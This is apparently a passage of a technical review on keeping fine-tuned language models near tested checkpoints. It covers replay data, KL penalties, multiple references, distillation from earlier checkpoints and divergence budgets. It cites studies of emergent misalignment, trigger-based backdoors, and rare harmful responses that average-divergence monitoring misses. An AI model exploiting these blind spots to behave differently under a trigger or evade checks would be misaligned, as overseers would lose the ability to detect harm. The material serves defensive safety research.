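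The bias tests show something similar. Supervised fine-tuning had made the largest model's choices between paired sentences more lopsided. The mix brought its averages back to 0.74 and 0.41 bits, almost exactly GPT-3's. But when the prompt included an instruction to use respectful language, PPO-ptx scored 0.24 bits on the second test, compared with 0.36 for GPT-3. The mix had restored the pretrained distribution on plain text, but not on text preceded by an instruction.

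### What the data term penalizes

The data term is the SFT loss with documents in place of example responses. If D is the distribution of documents, maximizing the average of ln π(d) minimizes KL(D ‖ π), the forward KL from the documents to the learner. Because the target is the text rather than the pretrained model, the learner can improve on that model, as PPO-ptx did on HellaSwag. A pretrained model already fits the documents fairly well, so the term has little effect at first and more as the learner forgets them.

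A KL penalty toward a reference policy uses the reverse direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref). To see the difference, suppose training raises the probability of one response to a prompt and scales down all the others by the same factor.

| Change in the response's probability | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| One in a million to 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.69 |
| One in a trillion to 0.5 | 13.1 | 0.69 |
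| One in a million to 0.999 | 13.8 | 6.9 |

In the second row, the reverse KL is half of ln 500,000, minus half of ln 2. The forward KL is almost exactly ln 2, because every response the old model normally gave is now half as likely. The forward KL depends almost not at all on how rare the new response used to be. With a forward KL limit of 1 nat, a learner can give a response up to 63 percent of the time, whether it used to appear once in a thousand responses or once in a trillion.

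Forward KL instead heavily penalizes the trained model for losing responses that the reference model gives. If the trained model gave only the new response, the forward KL would be infinite because the old responses would have zero probability, while the reverse KL would be 13.8 nats. This makes forward KL useful for preserving abilities. *RL's Razor* likewise found that forgetting correlates with the forward KL from the starting model to the trained one.

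The figures in the table are for divergence measured on the prompt in question, whereas the data term averages over documents. If one document in a million contained such a prompt followed by an ordinary response, the change in the second row would raise the average loss by less than a millionth of a nat. If no document contained the prompt, the data term wouldn't penalize the change, and only shared weights would restrain it.

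Shared weights provide some protection, because a change in how a model answers customers can also change how it predicts web pages, but developers can't rely on this. Chat prompts usually carry formatting that web pages lack, and a network can learn to behave differently when that formatting is present. Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only after a trigger, and a data term made up of documents without the trigger would have done little to correct that misbehavior.

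### Replay since InstructGPT

Moonshot AI used a similar auxiliary loss on hand-selected, high-quality samples when it trained Kimi K2 with reinforcement learning. The loss was meant to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of reinforcement learning tasks, and Moonshot AI credits it with a substantial improvement in generalization. Kimi K2's recipe has no fixed reference policy, so the auxiliary loss is the regularizer with a fixed target. But that target is a selection of good examples and doesn't hold the learner near the pretrained model.

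Most recent research on the method concerns supervised fine-tuning, where people call it replay. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) treats it as adding the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss as a regularizer. This addresses two problems with small datasets: the model overfits them quickly, and it drifts away from the pretraining data because it no longer sees any.

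Replay may also help a model learn its new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million came from the target domain. They moved some of the general web text from pretraining into fine-tuning, keeping the total amount of training the same. For instruction following, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much target data to match replay. The figure was 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code, which had been filtered out of the web text. Replay no longer helped when 75 percent of the target data was already in pretraining.

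They then fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models and found gains of up to 4.5 percent in web navigation and 2 percent in answering questions in Basque. They replayed public datasets that resemble Llama's training data, which Meta hasn't released. Other developers who fine-tune open-weight models face the same limitation and can't check how closely their substitute data matches the distribution they want to preserve. Kotha and Liang say that developers rarely use replay in supervised fine-tuning because they don't expect it to improve the target task.

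Lowering the learning rate also reduces forgetting but makes training take longer. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6 million parameters on English and fine-tuning them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. At low learning rates, halving the rate doubled the number of steps and no longer reduced forgetting. Replay avoided this trade-off between training time and forgetting.

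Replay does not fully make up for data missing from pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that models exposed to specialized data during pretraining kept their advantage over models that saw it only later, at every replay setting tested.

These experiments measure loss and skill in supervised training, mostly on small models. They make replay more attractive to developers, since it can be worth using for its performance gains alone, but they don't test whether it limits harmful behaviour that reinforcement learning rewards.

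### Adding an SFT loss to preference optimization

Developers also use a data term in DPO, where the text comes from the preference data instead of pretraining. Lambert gives the loss that Pang and colleagues used in 2024:

L = L_DPO + α · L_NLL,

where L_NLL is the negative log-probability of the preferred response and α is its weight. The added term discourages the learner from making the preferred response less likely, which DPO alone permits.

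In the earlier example, the preferred response became 20 nats less likely and the rejected one 60 nats less likely, which lowered the DPO loss by about 0.57 at β = 0.05. The added term rises by 20α, so the total loss increases for any α above about 0.03.

This keeps the recorded response likely but leaves most of the distribution unconstrained. A particular paragraph-long response may have a probability of e^−50, and the learner could keep it there while redistributing nearly all the remaining probability, without changing either term. The constraint is tighter if the data contain many varied responses to similar prompts, because the learner has to keep all of them likely.

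*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) provides a theoretical reason for adding an SFT loss. It starts from the problem that many reward functions fit the same limited set of comparisons. The learner therefore trains against an adversary that chooses the reward function. The adversary minimizes

η · E[ r(y) − r(b) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + L_data(r),

while the learner maximizes it. Here y comes from the learner, b comes from a baseline policy, η is a weight, and L_data measures how badly the reward function fits the comparisons. If no comparison says anything about some response, the adversary can give it a low reward without fitting the data any worse, so the learner gains nothing by gambling on it.

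The SFT loss comes out of this game in a few steps. Assume that the order of the two players doesn't matter, so the learner can respond to a known reward. Its best response is the exponential tilt, which makes the average of r(y) minus the KL penalty equal to β · ln Z. For the tilt, r(b) equals β · ln[ π(b)/π_ref(b) ] + β · ln Z. Subtracting cancels ln Z and leaves

η · β · E[ −ln π(b) ] + L_data + a constant.

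The first term is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses, and L_data becomes the DPO loss. If the baseline responses are the preferred ones, the combined loss is that of Pang and colleagues without its length adjustment.

The guarantee assumes partial coverage, meaning that the comparisons must be informative about the good policy the learner is measured against. Without that, the adversary can assign low rewards to good responses too. The guarantee also concerns the reward that explains people's judgments. If labelers consistently prefer flattery, or fail to notice a hidden flaw in a program, the true preference model contains the same mistake, and more data won't correct it. The proof supports caution about responses nobody has compared, which is related to the quantilizer's purpose, but it does not bound harm that the judgments leave out.

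### Mixing data or penalizing divergence on it

A developer who has a set of good responses can train on them directly, or use them only as places to measure the KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives three next words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at some point in a response, and the recorded response uses the first. Training on that response pushes the first word's probability toward 1. A KL penalty is zero at the original probabilities and resists changes to any of the three, so it preserves the model's own behaviour, including alternatives that the data don't contain.

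Selective Generalization compared two ways of using a separate set of helpful, honest and harmless responses to preserve a model's general good behaviour while it learned from new data. Applying a KL penalty on those responses preserved this behaviour much better than mixing them into the training data, even when the mixed-in responses were given extra weight. The researchers' explanation is that mixing mostly taught the model the patterns of that particular dataset, because the model had not written the responses itself.

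The dataset also had faults that make the comparison less fair to mixing. It consisted of preference pairs, and some preferred responses were good only compared with the rejected ones. Training on them teaches their flaws, whereas a KL penalty uses them only as context. The researchers agreed that the test was worth repeating with responses sampled from the reference model. In the mathematics experiments, the protective data covered only corrections of wrong claims about capital cities, a very narrow sample of good behaviour.

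Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, try to prevent drift by choosing the fine-tuning examples. They define drift as the forward KL from the original model to the fine-tuned one, averaged over a set of reference prompts. For a small change Δ in the weights, it is approximately

½ · Δᵀ F Δ,

where the matrix F, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly each change in the weights alters the outputs on those prompts. If g is the gradient of the loss on the new task, the best update within a drift limit and a size limit is proportional to −(F + αI)⁻¹ g when both limits bind. Suppose two directions would help the new task equally, but F is 25 for one and 1 for the other. With α = 1, the update moves 13 times as far in the second direction. SAFE-DRIFT then selects examples whose combined gradient comes closest to this update.

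In a test on 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the target was programming and the reference prompts measured stereotyping. Models trained using baseline selection methods with 10 or 20 percent replayed reference data improved less at programming and drifted more than those trained using SAFE-DRIFT, which didn't train on the reference data. Adding a KL penalty to two of the baselines reduced drift but usually lowered target accuracy. Jung and colleagues describe those results as different points on the same trade-off, so SAFE-DRIFT's advantage is clearer over replay than over a KL penalty. The experiment doesn't settle whether the penalty is better than replay.

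SAFE-DRIFT also shows the limits of relying on shared weights. Moving the weights in a direction where F is zero changes nothing on the reference prompts, to this approximation, so a drift limit does not restrict it. In the medical task, 77 percent of candidate examples helped partly through directions that affected the reference prompts, and protecting truthfulness with SAFE-DRIFT meant losing some medical accuracy. In training for emotional support conversations, with mathematics as the reference, only 8 percent did. Low overlap makes it easier to train a wanted behaviour without affecting the reference prompts, but a drift limit would also fail to restrain a harmful behaviour with equally low overlap.

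Jung and colleagues also show that the probability of any set of bad outputs can increase, on average, by at most the square root of half the drift. A drift of 0.02 nats allows an increase of up to 10 percentage points, and guaranteeing an increase of at most 0.01 percentage points would require a drift of 0.00000002 nats. The bound applies only to the reference prompts. Jung and colleagues warn that drift measured on an incomplete reference set may understate the real drift, and that their approximation might fail in reinforcement learning, where the weights can move much further.

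### What a data anchor can support

A data anchor provides a floor under common behaviour. If something makes up a share s of the data and the forward KL is at most K nats, the learner must still do it with a probability of at least

exp( −(K + ln 2)/s ).

At K = 1, a behaviour that makes up half the data keeps a probability of at least 3 percent. For a behaviour that makes up 1 percent of the data, the guaranteed minimum is negligible, so a rare good behaviour may disappear.

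Developers can use this floor for safety if they put the behaviour they want into the data. Suppose they add many dangerous requests, 99 percent paired with refusals and 1 percent with harmful answers. If the forward KL on those prompts stays below 0.1 nats, harmful answers can rise to at most about 13 percent. Filtering the data more carefully and keeping the divergence smaller would lower that figure. This helps protect against losing refusals altogether, but only for the kinds of requests in the data.

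This anchor is also easy to monitor, because developers can record the pretrained model's loss on held-out documents once and compare later checkpoints with that number, without keeping a second model in memory. A rise in loss indicates forgetting, even after many training stages and resets. Finding no rise is only weak evidence of safety, because a model can predict every document as well as before and still behave differently on a prompt unlike any of them.

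Human-written text remains human-written however many training stages follow, which is a reason to trust it as an anchor. That trust doesn't extend to the learner's responses, because the data term doesn't limit the density ratio, even on prompts that appear in the documents. A developer can therefore rely on a data anchor to preserve language, knowledge and frequently demonstrated habits, but needs some other limit for rare and severe harms.

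## Keeping an early checkpoint in force

A reference policy that follows the learner often helps training, but after enough updates it no longer keeps the learner close to a model that anyone has tested. A developer could let the reference move while also using an earlier checkpoint to limit how far the learner can go. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, mostly to protect a model's abilities rather than to limit rare harms.

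### A boundary for the moving reference

In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) worked with models that generate images from text by removing noise step by step. They first copied the learner into the reference every 32 steps, following the hard update of Gorbatovski and colleagues, and the model lost its ability to produce plausible images. They suspect that a degenerated reference can't keep the learner from degenerating.

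Kang and colleagues address this by limiting how far the reference can move from the pretrained model. The training program estimates the reference's divergence from the pretrained model and stops updating the reference once the estimate passes a threshold. Training then continues like ordinary DPO with a fixed reference. The researchers also considered penalizing the learner directly for diverging from the pretrained model, but expected this to restrict exploration.

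They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using five automatic scorers to compare the trained model's images with the pretrained model's. The average win rate was 69.4 percent with ordinary DPO and 76.8 percent with the bounded reference. Two changes to how training weights the denoising steps raised the latter to 78.8 percent. Cutting the penalty weight to a fifth gave only 69.5 percent. Resetting the reference to the pretrained model at the threshold, instead of freezing it there, gave a result within a tenth of a point of that. Without the boundary, frequent updates made scores fall sharply.

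A boundary like this can stop the ceilings on the density ratio from multiplying. If the frozen reference makes no response more than M times as likely as the pretrained model does, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the exact optimum makes no response more than M · exp(1/β) times as likely as the pretrained model does, however long training lasts. But a threshold on an average doesn't give a value for M. Kang and colleagues also use a crude estimate, which compares how well the two models predict a small sample of preferred images. If both predict them equally well on average, the estimate is zero even if the models generate very different images.

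Kang and colleagues tested only image models, and nobody appears to have published the same experiment on a language model. The divergence would be easier to estimate for a language model, which computes an exact probability for each response it generates.

### Penalizing divergence from two checkpoints

A developer can also penalize the learner for leaving either of two references. Let π_1 be a tested checkpoint and π_2 a more recent one, with penalty weights β_1 and β_2. Training maximizes

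E_π[ r(y) ] − β_1 · KL(π ‖ π_1) − β_2 · KL(π ‖ π_2).

Write β for β_1 + β_2, and w for the tested checkpoint's share, β_1/β. The two penalties add up to

β · E_π[ ln π(y) − w · ln π_1(y) − (1 − w) · ln π_2(y) ].

Apart from a constant, this is the penalty for a single reference proportional to π_1(y)^w · π_2(y)^(1−w), which is a weighted geometric mean. The optimum is the exponential tilt of that mean:

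π(y) ∝ π_1(y)^w · π_2(y)^(1−w) · exp( r(y)/β ).

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves this for any number of references. With forward KL penalties, the references combine into an ordinary weighted average instead.

The table shows the probability of B under each way of combining the references, for a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The two responses earn equal rewards, and the references have equal weight. The harmonic mean comes from a training method described below.

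| B under π_1 | B under π_2 | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

With the geometric mean, either reference can make B rare by giving it almost no probability, but only a probability of zero rules B out completely. When the tested checkpoint gives B once in a million times, the combination gives it once in a thousand. A large enough reward can still make B common. If B earns 1 more than A and β is 0.1, its probability rises from 0.001 to 0.96. With the ordinary average, a low probability from one reference can't keep B rare if the other reference makes it common.

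The combination also makes a wanted skill rare again if the recent checkpoint has learned it but the tested one never did.

The 2025 theory also shows that the learned policy's shortfall from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n for the penalized objective and 1/√n for the reward alone, where n is the number of preference pairs. These rates assume that every policy within some KL divergence of the combined reference also has a limited density ratio to it, which a safety argument would have to establish.

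Before this exact solution was available, *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2024) adapted DPO to several references by maximizing a simpler lower bound on the same objective. Its optimum tilts the weighted harmonic mean of the references, so a low probability from any one of them suppresses a response much more strongly. Before rescaling, the harmonic mean never exceeds π_1(y)/w, so at equal weights it is at most twice the tested checkpoint's probability. This resembles the pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues, which uses the lowest probability that any plausible model gives. Rescaling loosens the limit when the references disagree about most responses.

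Two other parts of the method affect how much influence a tested checkpoint has. For each preference pair, the method gives the most weight to the references that separate the two responses most sharply, so a tested checkpoint that barely separates them has little influence. The method also clips the other references' log-probabilities to a band around those of the starting model. If the starting model gives a response a log-probability of −100 and the band is 10 percent wide on each side, the clipped probability from another reference can be at most e^10, or about 22,000, times higher. Similar clipping could also limit how far a moving reference drifts from the starting model, but only on the recorded responses.

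Le and colleagues designed their method to pool the knowledge of several models, not to limit harm. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three small preference datasets. The method identified the preferred response more often than DPO in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 6.5 percentage points, and beat DPO by about 1.2 percent on general benchmarks.

For safety, the interesting case is one where π_2 moves and π_1 doesn't. Suppose the developer resets π_2 to the learner after every exact stage. The process settles when the learner equals π_2, and substituting π for π_2 in the formula for the optimum gives

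π(y) ∝ π_1(y) · exp( r(y)/β_1 ).

The learner therefore ends up where a single penalty of weight β_1 toward the tested checkpoint would have put it, no matter how many resets there are. In the earlier ten-stage example, resets at β = 1 raised the probability of a bad response with a reward of 1 from 0.001 to 0.96. If half of that β is used to penalize divergence from the original model instead, the probability reaches only about 0.007 after ten stages and stays there.

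The recent reference then changes only the path of training, but reset experiments by Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the path can affect quality. The safety limit depends only on β_1, which must still be about 0.43 for a ceiling of 10 when rewards are between 0 and 1.

### A safe model as the reference during fine-tuning

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models have good reason to keep a fixed safety reference, because even harmful examples from a narrow domain can cause emergent misalignment. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. They then repeated the training with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 toward the original model, computed on the same examples.

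They measured the percentage of misaligned answers both to general questions and to questions like those in the training data. The second percentage shows whether the model still learned its narrow task.

| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, penalty | Trained task, no penalty | Trained task, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
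| Medicine | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed more than 90 percent of the broad misalignment in every case. But the original model, which served as the reference, gave misaligned answers only 0.08 percent of the time, so the rate with the penalty was still roughly 5 to 28 times higher. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would have allowed at most a tenfold increase. These ratios are rough, because each figure comes from a single run and the original rate is too low to measure precisely.

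How much the penalty reduced accuracy depended on how unfamiliar the task was. One harmless task swapped the meanings of arithmetic operators. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy on the three versions with swapped meanings, while the penalized model scored 0 or 1 percent, no better than before training. But the penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, where accuracy was 44.6 percent with the penalty and 41.6 percent without it. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter model, the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7 to 87.7 percent.

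A data anchor did better overall than the KL penalty. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5 percent ordinary instruction examples, choosing ones that misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did. This removed 94 percent of the broad misalignment on average and still let the model learn every task, including the swapped operators. However, 11 to 15 percent of the model's answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with about 2 percent or less under the KL penalty.

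In *Selective Generalization*, by contrast, a KL penalty worked better than mixing in data. *Selective Generalization* measured the penalty on a separate set of good responses, whereas Kaczér and colleagues measured it on the examples the model was supposed to learn from, so it interfered with the intended learning. A penalty on general prompts might avoid much of that interference. *OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) supports this indirectly. In its comparison of training methods on five pretrained models, changes in a model's predictions outside the trained domain tracked its forgetting more consistently than changes inside it.

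The protection also lasts only while the penalty is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that a little more training without the penalty is enough for the misalignment to spread. A developer who relies on a safety reference therefore has to keep using it in every later stage of training.

### Ways back

The simplest way to undo drift is to use an earlier checkpoint from the same run. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code learn the task before they become broadly misaligned. For each model, the researchers looked for the last checkpoint with no statistically significant loss of alignment compared with a model trained on secure code. It usually came between steps 8 and 24, and by then the models had learned 93 percent of the task on average. This is encouraging for misalignment that tests can detect, but a change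 too rare to be statistically significant could already be present at that checkpoint.

Developers can also average the new weights with earlier ones, and the choice of earlier weights affects how far the model can drift. *GLiDE* (2026), a decision model built from Qwen3.8-27B, went through five short training rounds, each ending with an equal average of the new weights and the weights from the start of that round. If every round moved the weights one unit in the same direction, this averaging would halve each step and leave the model 2.5 units from where it began. Averaging with the checkpoint from before the first round instead would leave it 0.97 units away, and it would stay within 1 unit after any number of rounds. WARP's final interpolation is toward a fixed checkpoint of this kind, its original SFT weights.

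A third way back is on-policy distillation, in which the learner writes responses and an earlier checkpoint, acting as teacher, scores them. Each token's advantage is

ln[ π_teacher(token) / π(token) ],

so the learner becomes less likely to choose tokens that the teacher finds improbable. This amounts to a KL penalty with the reward removed. According to Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from an AI company, the change takes one line in a reinforcement learning program that already has such a penalty.

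Thinking Machines tested keeping an early checkpoint in force after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on internal company documents. One test, IF-eval, measures how well a model follows instructions, and the other consists of questions about the documents.

| Model | Company knowledge | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
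| The same, then distilled from Qwen3-8B | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six lost points and kept the new knowledge. The recovery took about 100 steps, according to Thinking Machines' software documentation. Ordinary supervised training on the old model's responses is less reliable. When the company fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on samples of the model's own output, which should not have changed the model, its IF-eval score fell.

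The new knowledge probably survived because the distillation prompts came from a general chat dataset. Matching the old checkpoint on every prompt would have erased that knowledge. The method therefore restores old behaviour only on the kinds of prompts it uses. It also corrects only responses the learner generates. At the company's default of 256 responses per step, 100 steps produce 25,600 responses, so a harmful response with a probability of 0.0001 would appear two or three times on average.

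Several developers now use distillation to combine or recover skills. The last training stage of *GLM-5* uses the final checkpoints of its earlier supervised and reinforcement learning stages as teachers, each on prompts from its own training set. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 as another model with such a stage. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a first round of distillation lasts 30 steps and produces a "self-anchor" for the second. The second round improves chat and vision while keeping the learner near that anchor on reasoning and agent tasks. These anchors protect skills, but NVIDIA's dates only from the previous round.

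Recovery of lost skills is also partial. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) found that earlier checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run could solve many tasks that the best checkpoint could not. Using the earlier checkpoints as teachers improved overall results in all five domains tested, but some lost skills did not return and performance on some tasks got worse.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead adjusts the weights directly to restore safety. On harmful examples, the correlation between the restored and original models' losses reached 0.996 by the third step, while on ordinary instructions it rose only from 0.014 to 0.460. But a high correlation does not show that the two models' losses match. If the restored model made every harmful response 100 times as likely as the original did, each loss would be lower than the original's by the same amount, and the correlation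 would still be 1.

### A budget for total divergence

Developers can choose one tested checkpoint and limit the final model's divergence from it, whatever combination of stages and references they use. To measure this divergence, they would sample complete responses from the final model to prompts like those it will receive in deployment, then average the log-ratio of the final model's probability for each response to the checkpoint's.

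Average KL is a poor detector of rare harm. If training raises the probability of a harmful response from one in a billion to one in a thousand, that adds only about 0.013 nats to the average. The budget would have to be about 0.006 nats on each prompt to guarantee, on its own, that an event with probability 0.000001 stays below 0.001. An average of 0.006 nats across prompts wouldn't be enough, since the model could diverge by 6 nats on one prompt in a thousand and not at all on the rest.

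Developers should therefore also record the largest log-ratios and read the responses that produced them. If an event's probability rises from p to s, the log-ratio averages at least ln(s/p) over the responses containing the event, however the model words them. In the example above, this minimum is 13.8 nats, and about ten of 10,000 sampled responses would contain the event.

Long reasoning makes the tail harder to interpret, because 13.8 nats would be hard to notice among the hundreds that harmless changes in wording can add. Scoring the answer separately helps, but the tested checkpoint may assign a bad answer a fairly high probability given the reasoning that leads to it. In an example from Thinking Machines, a teacher model penalized the steps where a student model's solution went wrong but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. Developers therefore need the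 score for the whole response and the score for the answer, along with the text.

The old checkpoint can also be a poor reference when prompts change. Suppose a new tool requires a 30-token command in a format absent from the checkpoint's training data, and the checkpoint gives each token a probability of 0.1. One harmless command then adds 69 nats, enough to use up almost any KL budget. The swapped operators in the experiment by Kaczér and colleagues caused a similar problem, because the original model still used the old meanings and the penalty therefore counted correct answers as drift.

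Missing real misuse is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. If the checkpoint would itself misuse the new tool, the learner can do the same with a log-ratio near zero. Describing the tool and its format in both models' prompts reduces false alarms, but it doesn't make the checkpoint trustworthy in a setting where nobody has tested it. Developers would have to test the checkpoint with the new tools or switch to a newer one that passes those tests. Switching is also a reference reset, but it is based on evidence about harm rather than on stalled rewards.

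No developer appears to report such a figure for a released model, measured against a named, tested checkpoint over whole responses to deployment prompts. The closest figures come from research, such as Kini and colleagues' estimates of how far small reasoning models diverge from an instruction-tuned model. Developers who distil from earlier checkpoints already compute the necessary log-ratios during training. To report a total divergence, they would mainly need to use the tested checkpoint as the teacher, use deployment prompts, and sum the log-ratios over all the tokens in each response.
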